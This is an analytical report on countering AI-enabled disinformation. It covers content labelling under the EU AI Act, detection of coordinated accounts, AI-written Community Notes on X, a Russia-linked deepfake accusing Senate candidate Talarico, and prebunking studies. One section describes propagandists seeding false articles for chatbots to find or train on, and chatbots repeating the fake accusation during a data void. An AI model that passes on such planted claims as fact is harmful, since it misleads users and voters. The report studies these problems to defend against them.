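A missing record is stronger evidence that a file is fake when more genuine files have one. Suppose 5% of genuine news videos carry a record and no fakes do. A missing record then raises the odds that a video is fake by only about 5%. If 95% of genuine videos carried one, a missing record would raise those odds twentyfold. Until adoption is widespread, people may also misinterpret a missing label. Lin and colleagues warn that labeling only some fakes on a platform could lead users to trust misleading content that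 has no label.

Even before most of the internet adopts digital signatures, a government can require them on every order, cable and surveillance image that its own staff and allies produce, and treat anything unsigned as suspect. Signatures could therefore protect leaders from forged documents well before they do much for the public. They would not help with a genuine document from a source who has been deceived.

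### What European law requires people to see

Besides hidden marks, the AI Act requires visible labels on deepfakes and on AI text about matters of public interest, and chatbots must tell people that they are talking with AI. These rules also took effect on August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code of practice is voluntary, but providers that do not join it must show that they meet the requirements of the European Commission's guidelines in some other way. The same duties apply to companies outside Europe that offer their systems on the EU market.

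The rules don't ensure that an AI developer's marks survive or that readers can detect them. Companies that only pass on other people's AI content don't count as deployers, according to the law firm William Fry, and the guidelines encourage them to preserve marks but don't require it. Ball adds that most people have no access to the detectors that can read a hidden mark, so someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

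A covert foreign operation will ignore the EU AI Act's transparency rules. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the rules can strengthen transparency and accountability but can't by themselves address the broader threats to European democracies. The rules may help most by making commercial AI systems less convenient for propagandists.

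### Networks of accounts

Network analysis uses records of what accounts posted, shared and followed, and when, to flag groups that behave more alike than independent people would. Suppose five obscure articles are each shared by one user in a thousand. If people chose articles independently, a given user would have a one in a quadrillion chance of sharing all five, so twenty accounts that shared them all would almost certainly have something in common.

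A sudden protest can look much like a foreign campaign, because accounts may behave alike for innocent reasons. Fans of one commentator, for example, often share the same links. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends and memes often align people's attention through emotion or shared identity, without any deliberate strategy.

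According to *TeleTwin*, most detection methods look for identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing, all similarities that AI swarms can avoid. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts already vary their posting times and imitate the language of real communities. One response is to record each account's actions as a sequence and look for repeated patterns or sudden changes, such as when a gardening account starts posting about missile defense.

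It is hard to know how well detectors work in practice. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random sampling often inflates scores on standard tests of bot detection. It recommends training a detector on one election and testing it on a later one, because detectors often fail as the fake personas change.

A campaign can't hide everything. Its accounts can use different words and post at different hours, but to have much effect they need to promote the same claim or attack the same person while it matters. If this makes them even slightly different statistically from ordinary users, enough data should expose them, by the argument of Chakraborty and colleagues. Platforms can also check login and payment records that outsiders don't see, and AI companies can look for campaigns among their own users.

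Network analysis takes time to collect enough data, so an operation that runs for three days before a vote may end before the evidence is strong enough to act on. It works better against slow campaigns, such as a long effort to weaken support for an alliance.

This method also has a political advantage. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a platform can judge whether accounts are authentic and independent without ruling on what is true. They propose optional "AI shields" that would let users see or hide posts from accounts that resemble a swarm. But *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) raises concerns about surveillance and consent, and that methods for silencing coordinated groups could be used against minorities.

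### What a correct detection achieves

Telling people that AI wrote a message may do little to weaken it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label.

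Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, and the label probably did not reduce persuasion by more than about 1.7 points. The labels also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

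The researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors and chosen topics on which few people have strong views. They also labeled the AI an expert. A label reading "from a foreign government" might have a very different effect. Older people did respond less to the AI label than to the human one. The data are from 2024, when people had less experience with AI.

Other evidence is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But Gallegos and colleagues measured whether arguments changed people's minds, and people's opinion of an argument is a poor guide to that. Labels may also reduce how many people engage with a message. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence of this in Uuk's newsletter.

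Voters also can't tell from an AI label whether a message is deceptive. Newspapers, charities and domestic parties all use AI to write accurate messages, and foreign agents can write lies without it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the draft EU guidelines required labels on deepfakes even when nobody meant to deceive. Suppose that, in the earlier example, AI writes 90% of hostile posts and 30% of legitimate ones. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 9,000 hostile posts and 297,000 legitimate ones, so only about 3% of the flagged posts would be hostile.

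The distinction matters less for evidence than for arguments. If a leader receives a supposed recording of an enemy general giving an order, proof that AI generated the voice is proof that the recording is forged. The leader can discard it, although the general may still have given the order.

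## Whether AI fact-checking can answer a lie in time

Proving that a recording is fake does not show what really happened. Fact-checkers try to find out what did, and AI now does much of their research and writing. But uncovering facts that nobody has published is still slow, and so is getting a correction to people who saw the lie. Both delays mattered in October 2026, when a fake video accused a candidate for the US Senate of a crime.

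### The steps of a fact-check

A fact-checker has to find a claim worth checking, gather evidence, judge the claim, write a correction and deliver it. The social network X runs one of the largest systems in which AI helps with these steps. Its Community Notes feature lets users propose short corrections to posts, called notes, and rate one another's proposals. Since September 2025, outsiders have also been able to run AI programs that propose notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the most productive of these programs, the Community Writer, as it worked in June 2026. They work for SpaceXAI, which built the program.

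X's users find many of the claims by requesting a note on a post or asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. X sorts these posts into feeds for the AI programs. The largest feed has 57 times as many posts as the smallest. A post enters the largest feed first and reaches the smallest only after many users have questioned it. A program that relies on the smallest feed therefore checks few harmless posts but starts late. X opens the larger feeds only to programs with a good record.

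AI can do the next three steps without human help. The Community Writer has two versions of Grok research the post, and either can decline to write if the post needs no correction or the sources are inadequate. Each version writes up to three drafts, and other models discard those that seem likely to fail. The program can try again after 45 minutes, when users may have added suggestions, and it revises unsuccessful notes after one hour and three hours.

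X still relies on people to decide whether a note is shown to everyone. A note needs about ten ratings, and people who usually disagree with one another have to find it helpful. This rule makes it harder for a mistaken AI or a group of fake accounts to publish a false correction, but collecting the ratings takes time. Among notes still waiting for a verdict, 54% had fewer than ten ratings. More AI-written notes would worsen the shortage of ratings, so the Community Writer deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail.

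In February 2026, X added a more collaborative way to write Community Notes. Grok drafts a note and then refines it using people's ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

### The Talarico case

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, taught at a middle school in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013. Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that has long made fake whistleblower videos, based a false accusation on that job.

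- **September 2026:** Someone created the X account that would later post the accusation. X listed Romania as the country where the user signed up.
- **October 19:** Early voting opened in Texas.
- **October 20:** The account posted two videos in which a man claiming to be a former student said that Talarico had sexually assaulted him in 2012. They drew more than 850,000 views within 24 hours.
- **October 21, morning:** Almost a day after the videos appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.
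- **October 21, later:** Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) quoted the real former student, who said that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. The research firm Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516 the same day.
- **October 22:** The fact-checking organization PolitiFact reported that X had suspended the account but that other accounts had since shared the accusation. Ravitch (2026), in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake*, reprints part of its article.
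- **November 3:** Election day.

The number of people who saw the videos is uncertain. The security company Alethea's figure of 850,000 counts views, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), and one person can view a video several times. Some of the viewers may also have been bots. Four days before the videos appeared, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fake posts about Democratic candidates (quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos*, 2026). The view count also doesn't measure how many people believed the accusation or changed their vote.

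An AI system could not have exposed the lie from public records alone, because most of the story's details were true and matched those records. Talarico had taught that subject at that school in that year, and the man whose name and likeness the forgers used had been his student.

Lead Stories refuted the claim by calling the former student. An online detector also rated the two videos as more than 99% likely to be AI-generated, but detectors make too many mistakes to settle such a case alone. AI might have found the man's number faster, but the refutation still depended on him answering the phone.

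### Data voids

Google's and Microsoft's systems repeated the accusation because of a data void, meaning a lack of reliable information online. Chatbots with web access answer questions about recent events from what they find there, and for most of the first day they could find posts repeating the accusation but no authoritative rebuttal. When Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on October 21, it found no reports of the accusation from established outlets.

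Invented events are especially likely to create data voids. Witnesses and reporters soon produce independent accounts of a real event, but reliable sources have no reason to write about an invented one until the lie becomes news.

The systems almost certainly found the accusation by searching the web, because developers could not have trained them on a post less than a day old. Their mistake was how they presented it. Talarico had been accused, so a bare "yes" to NewsGuard's question would have been true but badly misleading. A good answer would have said that the accusation came from a recently created account and that no news organization had confirmed it. Google's AI Overview even cited pages that did not mention the matter.

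Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks AI companies should make chatbots tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. This defense is much faster than fact-checking, because a chatbot can recognize that it has only one weak source without knowing whether the claim is true. The warning would also appear on some true stories in their first hours, including those of genuine whistleblowers, but it would be accurate for them too.

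Once fact-checkers publish a rebuttal, chatbots can find it and pass it on to anyone who asks, so a short article that few people would read can correct many people's beliefs. Chatbots therefore tend to help the attacker in the first hours and the defender afterwards.

### Whether Russia seeds chatbots on purpose

Researchers disagree about whether Russian networks deliberately plant false claims for AI systems to find. Most of the argument concerns the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which publishes more than 10,000 articles a day in at least 46 languages, according to an estimate reported by the Daily Declaration (2025). Deliberate seeding would explain why the network publishes so much for so few readers. The articles could enter training data or turn up when chatbots search the web.

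NewsGuard announced in March 2025 that the Moscow-based Pravda network had "infected" Western AI tools. It had tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, found much less. In April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each several times from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one warned that the claim was unverified or disputed, and only four used the link to support a falsehood.

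Alyukov and colleagues argue that NewsGuard's figure was too high because NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get around safeguards and counted answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules.

The researchers conclude that data voids explain the results better than deliberate seeding does. They reason that if seeding had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda sites in answer to many kinds of question. Instead, 14 of the 34 citations came in response to NewsGuard's very specific questions, and the other 20 came in response to similar questions that the researchers wrote about details only Pravda sites had covered.

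This evidence does not rule out deliberate seeding. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that nobody else had written about, and a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day can cover many of them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a data void artificially. Their results are better evidence against the stronger claim that the network had changed what chatbots say about well-covered subjects. They call the study preliminary, and it covered only English-language questions on a single day.

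Later tests suggest that the problem persists. NewsGuard found in January 2026 that 11 leading AI tools repeated false claims about controversial news topics more than 28% of the time, though not all of these claims came from Russia. Decode39 describes a NewsGuard test of Anthropic's Claude that included a Russian story about a nonexistent Human Rights Watch report, which supposedly found that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing one river to avoid the draft. Ukrainian officials put deaths during illegal crossings of all the country's borders at 70 in about four years. An invented report is a typical data void because hardly anyone except its inventors would write about it.

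In the Talarico case, Brandt says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or benefited by accident. The motive makes little difference to the defense. If chatbots find false claims through search, developers can give more weight to reliable sources and warn users when there are none. If the claims have entered a model's training data, developers have to filter the data and retrain the model, which is harder.

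### How well AI-written notes work

By June 2026 the Community Writer was producing 52% of the notes that X showed publicly. When other writers also proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown each day had risen by 86% in about a year, which Miller and colleagues attribute partly to AI. Much of this was new coverage, since 42% of the posts with a public note had only AI-written ones. But 30% had only human-written ones, so people still catch many things that AI misses. These figures don't measure what share of misleading posts ever gets a note.

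An independent test found that AI can write notes that people with different politics accept. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings by ordinary contributors to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human ones on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 100, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time, so the difference in quality was modest. Raters were more likely to say that the AI notes cited good sources and used neutral language, and less likely to call them argumentative. But they were also more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary,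 often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

Despite the better ratings, X showed only 13% of these AI notes publicly, compared with 18% of the human ones. X let AI programs see a post only after enough users had flagged it. When a post received both kinds of note, the human one came first 66% of the time. Late notes collect fewer ratings, which the scoring system penalizes. The Community Writer did better on speed five months later, probably largely because X's larger feeds include posts that few users have questioned.

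Li and Bakker's AI writer did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where plenty of good sources exist. It had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content, partly because it had no special tools for detecting fakes. It would be weak on a new deepfake of a candidate, which is AI-generated and which no sources cover yet.

### Whether AI fact-checks help people judge the news

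Early evidence was discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with verdicts from an early version of ChatGPT. It correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did.

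The AI's errors and uncertain answers explain part of this result. People believed true headlines less when the AI wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure. If chatbots admit when they have little information, as proposed, "I am not sure" may therefore leave people more inclined to believe a lie. A warning should probably say what is missing, for example that no news organization has confirmed the claim.

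Later results are better, though they measure different things. Costello and colleagues found that an immediate AI rebuttal more than reversed the effect of a misleading conversation. Li and Bakker's raters preferred AI notes, but a rating of "helpful" does not prove that a note made anyone's beliefs more accurate. Miller and colleagues cite two studies of what people do after a note appears. One found a 46% drop in reposts, and the other found a 62% reduction in the spread of misleading posts. Both studies covered Community Notes in general, so they show the value of attaching a note to a post, whoever wrote it.

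### What a correction at hour twelve can still do

Suppose a million people will eventually watch a false video, each of them once. Half watch it in the first six hours, and half of those remaining watch it in each six-hour period after that. By hour twelve, 750,000 people have seen the video, so even a perfect correction published then can prevent or accompany only the last 250,000 views.

If the note cuts later views by 46%, the same proportion as the drop in reposts, it prevents 115,000 views. The remaining 135,000 views are of the video with the correction attached.

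| Correction appears | Views still to come | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 89% | 41% |
| Hour 3 | 71% | 33% |
| Hour 6 | 50% | 23% |
| Hour 12 | 25% | 12% |
| Hour 24 | 6% | 3% |

Speed matters more here than the strength of the correction. A note at hour three that cuts later views by 46% prevents more views than removing the video at hour twelve, which would prevent 25%. This result depends on how quickly interest fades. If the second half of the views came evenly over the next 90 hours, 47% of all views would still be to come at hour twelve, and removing the video then would prevent more than the note.

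A platform can also send the correction to people who have already seen the video. If a third of the 750,000 earlier viewers read it, it would reach another 250,000 people, as many as it could affect by staying attached to the post. X can tell which accounts loaded a video, so a platform like it could do this with little extra work. The correction would still miss people who heard the story from a friend or a chatbot.

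Attackers can gain more time before a correction appears by reposting the video from new accounts, as other users did with the accusation against Talarico. If the platform recognizes the copies, it can attach the existing correction to each one immediately. A new version of the story would need a new check, unless people had already learned to expect that kind of lie.

The deadline is also different for each person. Early voting in Texas had already begun when the Talarico videos appeared, so some people could have watched them and voted before anyone reached the former student. When a leader faces a forged report, a correction only has to reach one office, but it has to get there before the leader acts. Public fact-checking will rarely be that fast, so in the first hours of a crisis the staff may have to rely on what their own government already knows.

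## Whether people can be forewarned

Prebunking, or inoculation, warns people before they see a lie, whereas a correction usually reaches them afterward. It depends on the defender guessing what an attacker will claim or what kind of trick the attacker will use. In experiments, short warnings about a trick help people recognize it, but much of the benefit fades within weeks. Researchers also disagree about whether the warnings teach people to tell true from false or only make them more suspicious of everything. More suspicion could help a state that only wants to spread doubt.

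### How inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961. As *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts, he compared it to vaccination because meeting a weakened argument prepares people to resist a stronger one, much as a weakened germ prepares the body. An inoculation therefore includes a mild example of the trick as well as a warning and a refutation.

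*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes inoculation against a single claim from inoculation against a technique. Before an election, a message about a claim might explain how officials protect the vote count from hackers. A message about a technique might teach people to recognize scapegoating, whoever is being blamed. Defenders can teach people to recognize a technique without predicting the specific claim, but this may do little against a lie that doesn't use the technique.

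One form of inoculation is the online game Bad News, in which players create and spread misinformation on a simulated social network and learn six common techniques by using them. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made 90-second videos instead for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). Each video warns viewers about one technique, explains what is wrong with it and shows a harmless, funny example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

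AI can write inoculations against specific claims. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) gave a language model an article promoting an election rumor, official information about election security and a carefully tested set of instructions. The model wrote a short article that described the rumor and refuted it. To answer a new rumor, a defender only has to swap in a new example.

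### What the trials found

Roozenbeek and colleagues first tested their videos in six online experiments with 6,464 people, who watched either an inoculation video or a neutral one and then rated ten invented social media posts. In the first five experiments, the videos improved people's recognition of the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They improved judgments of which posts to trust by only 0.10 to 0.32, and decisions about what to share by 0.10 to 0.22.

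The effect was smaller on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one of two videos as an advertisement. Within a day, some of them saw a multiple-choice question about which trick a headline used. The 11,432 viewers who responded answered correctly about five percentage points more often than 11,200 similar users who had not seen a video. This was just under the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

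A later trial on Instagram found a much larger gain. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed young adults in Britain a 19-second video about fearmongering. In a poll afterwards, 60% of viewers correctly identified the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of a control group, and the gap was just as large five months later. But the video was probably not the only difference between the groups. The viewers had all watched at least half of it and may have been more engaged from the start, since the researchers got 403 answers by targeting 45,285 of them but had to target 188,137 control users to get the same number.

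In both field trials, every test headline contained a trick, so people who had merely become suspicious of all headlines could also have scored higher. People may also fail to notice a trick when nobody asks them about it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* and found that inoculation did little.

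Before the 2024 US election, Linegar and colleagues ran a tougher test of their AI-written inoculations. They had 4,293 registered voters read either an inoculation or an unrelated article about office work, followed immediately by a persuasive article promoting one of five election rumors. On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumor rose from 4.89 to 5.32 without the inoculation and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 with it. The inoculation therefore kept the persuasive article from raising belief in the rumor, but it prevented only about half of the damage to people's confidence in the national vote count.

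A week later, the effect on belief in the rumor was smaller but still present, while the effect on confidence was no longer detectable. Articles that people helped write worked no better than those the AI wrote alone, so a defender could prepare answers to hundreds of likely rumors with little effort. The method still needs an example of the rumor and reliable information to refute it, and nobody had either before the fake accusation against James Talarico appeared.

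Some forms of protection fade faster than others. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. A text about scientific agreement on climate change had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The Bad News game had an effect of 0.78 at first, but by day nine the effect was 0.24, small enough to be due to chance. Videos could still work after a month. Protection lasted longest in people who remembered the lesson best, which suggests that defenders should repeat it.

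Repetition is affordable. At the Instagram video's cost of $8.25 per thousand showings, showing it 50 million times a month for a year would cost about $5 million. Defenders have already worked on this scale. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a campaign of such videos reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections.

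### Better judgment or more suspicion

People who reject more false headlines after an inoculation may have become better judges, or they may be rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, can separate the two. It uses the same two rates as the tests of AI detectors. Here the hit rate is the share of false headlines that a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true headlines that the person wrongly rejects. A standard measure of discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds apart, is

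d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table shows a voter before training and after two imaginary kinds of it.

| | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| Training that only raises suspicion | 76% | 35% | 1.09 |
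| Training that improves judgment | 76% | 20% | 1.55 |

Testing people only on false headlines would make both kinds of training look equally good. But most news is true, and training that only raises suspicion also makes people reject true headlines. If a voter sees 100 false headlines and 900 true ones, such training leads the voter to reject 16 more of the false ones and 135 more of the true ones.

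People already lean slightly toward doubt. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, gathered 303 results from experiments with 194,438 people. In 203 of the results, people made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied signal detection theory to five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. Where the true and false items were comparable, the games did not make people better at telling them apart. Players only became more likely to call any item false.

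Inoculation researchers Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all the data came from the research group's own studies. He knows of no flaw shared by those studies, but if there were one, such as false items that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of the same studies would not correct it.

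*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* also supports the critics. It pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation made them more willing to call information false but no better at telling true information from false. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at this, without making them more suspicious, so some of the problem may be lack of effort.

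The two sides may partly be measuring different skills. In the experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues, people had to tell manipulative posts, which did not always make false claims, from neutral ones. Learning to notice alarming language helps with that task, but it helps people tell true from false only if liars use alarming language more than honest writers do. A true report of an air raid may be alarming, and van der Linden and colleagues partly concede this when they say that emotional content is not always misleading. A propagandist can also have an AI rewrite a lie in the calm style of a news agency, so training people to spot manipulation techniques should work best against careless attackers.

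### What a liar gains from general distrust

Other defenses can also make people doubt true information. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States, fact-checks that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points on a four-point scale and belief in true ones by 0.11. Tips on spotting biased news made Americans doubt true statements but didn't noticeably help them reject false ones.

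These side effects were small, and Hoes and colleagues found no significant effects of any kind in Hong Kong. In the United States, both the benefits and the harms had disappeared a week later. The researchers did not test inoculation itself.

A guilty politician can exploit doubt by claiming that genuine evidence is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of doing this the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then read a denial that the researchers had invented for the politician.

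Politicians gained support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation when people had read about it. In one experiment, 44% of people opposed the politician when there was no response, compared with 32% to 34% after the false claim. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. The tactic mostly failed when people had seen video of the scandal, but the researchers collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so it may work better against video now. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the research, adds that a fact-check can eliminate the politician's gain.

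*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a matter of probability, with a denial becoming more believable as people come to think fakes are more common. Suppose a genuine recording shows a minister taking a bribe, and voters have no other evidence. If they think 5% of such recordings are fake, they should give the minister's denial a 5% chance of being true. If a year of warnings about deepfakes persuades them that 40% are fake, that chance rises to 40%.

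States can use the same excuse. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses how it might work at the International Criminal Court, where a government could claim that footage of its soldiers abusing detainees was fabricated. The claim could help the government in the proceedings even if the judges eventually reject it.

A state that only wants to cause confusion could therefore benefit from a badly designed defense. Suppose it is moving troops toward a border and wants the neighboring public to ignore true reports about them. In the table, training that only raises suspicion lowers the share of true headlines people accept from 80% to 65%, which helps the state without it having to make anyone believe a lie. Training that improves judgment doesn't help the state in this way.

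So far there is little sign of a large gain of this kind. Simchon and colleagues found no general rise in suspicion, and Schiff and colleagues found that false claims that something was fake did not reduce trust in the media. But protection fades, so a government would have to repeat its warnings for years, and these studies did not test how that repetition affects trust. A warning about a specific claim seems safer than a general one, especially if it also includes the correct information. The articles by Linegar and colleagues did both, and they increased people's knowledge of facts about elections.

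### Warnings about AI conversation

The tricks in the YouTube videos are a poor guide to the AI persuaders that did best in experiments. Those systems wrote long replies full of plausible facts, which need not contain scapegoating or false dilemmas. A warning about the persuader's motives may be more useful. Orchinik and Rand tested a short warning that AI can be instructed to persuade, and it roughly halved the change in people's views.

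Inoculation combines a warning with a weakened example of the argument, and these experiments used only the warning. In one experiment, the AI argued about housing policy with either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, it argued about one of 15 political questions. The researchers found no sign that the warning worked better in some of these cases than in others. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference either. In earlier research, labeling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive, so the useful part of the warning is probably the information about motive.

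It is less clear whether people can apply such a warning selectively. Every chatbot in these experiments tried to change the person's views, so the results don't show how people would treat one that was correcting a lie. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, a second AI's rebuttal more than undid the effect of a misleading AI. If a warning given between the two conversations had halved the rebuttal's effect, people would have ended up 4 points above their original belief instead of almost 6 below it. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is mildly reassuring. They call for research on how to protect people without losing the benefits of accurate AI.

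They also gave the warning just before the conversation and measured views right afterward. A covert foreign account won't give a warning, so people would have to remember an earlier one, or the platform would have to show one whenever an unfamiliar account started to discuss politics.

A full inoculation might work better. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that people need to experience the ways AI fails as well as hear about them. For example, a chatbot could argue one side of a question and then list the facts it left out. That would give people practice noticing omissions, the skill they need against an AI that misleads with true statements.

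### Governments that reveal an attack in advance

An intelligence service may know in advance what an attacker will say, while others who inoculate the public have to guess. In early February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, US officials announced that Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invasion. Like an inoculation, the announcement warned people about one lie and described it in a weakened form.

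Nobody can measure how much the announcement achieved, because there was no comparison group. An attacker can also respond to a disclosure by changing the plan. The public then sees a warning about something that never happened and can't tell whether the warning deterred the attack or was mistaken. After several such warnings, people may stop listening.

Disclosure also works only if people trust the government that makes it. The US officials did not publish their evidence, because doing so could have exposed their sources. Allied leaders are easier to convince than the public, since a government can show them some of the intelligence in private.

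A dishonest government could abuse forewarning to exploit the liar's dividend, discrediting real evidence before it comes out. If a minister knows that a genuine recording is about to leak, the government can announce that a foreign power is preparing a fake. Voters would then be primed to disbelieve the real recording. This would be harder if independent experts could inspect the intelligence behind the warning.

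People can also learn how foreign operations work without their government announcing each one. Kedian (2026), in *The Insiders Know How Covert Foreign Malign Influence Works. You Should Too*, argues that Americans should not wait for a future administration or Congress to rebuild official defenses, and that national defense should include teaching the public about covert influence. With such teaching, Texans could have known that Storm-1516 makes fake whistleblower videos, though they could not have learned from it whether a particular accuser was real.

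## Whether AI advisers can protect leaders from deception

A head of government can order staff to find out whether a particular accuser is real, which teaching the public about foreign operations can't settle. Staff can call a supposed sender back, open classified files and ask an allied intelligence service what it has seen. An AI adviser could speed up most of this work, and it helps most when it has evidence the attacker could not tamper with. But it also gives attackers a new target, because anyone who corrupts the adviser reaches the leader through a source the leader already trusts.

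A lie that convinces one president can start a war, even if a lie that persuades one voter in a hundred may change nothing. Because there are so few leaders, a government can protect each one individually. Secrecy makes it harder to forge intelligence, because attackers can't see the files a forgery has to match. But it also prevents journalists and the public from examining a forged intercept as they would a public video, so if a leader's staff miss the forgery, probably nobody else will catch it.

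### Impostors who reached officials

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used AI to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of the five, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025) reports that, according to the cable, the aim was probably to get into accounts or obtain information. An impostor with that aim needs to get a reply more than to change the target's mind.

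Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, exchanged messages in 2026 with someone posing as Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's chief of staff, until he became suspicious. The Associated Press' *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026) attributes the story to unnamed officials who spoke to Politico. Burnham had held office for less than a month and wanted good relations with the White House, which gave him reason to answer quickly. An Al Jazeera article, reprinted as the Dominican Republic Post's *British PM Burnham duped by White House impostor* (2026), adds that he sent only a few messages "of no significance" and told the authorities. The White House said the incident did not involve any hacking of Wiles's devices, so a call to her usual number would probably have exposed the impostor. Neither report establishes that the impostor used AI.

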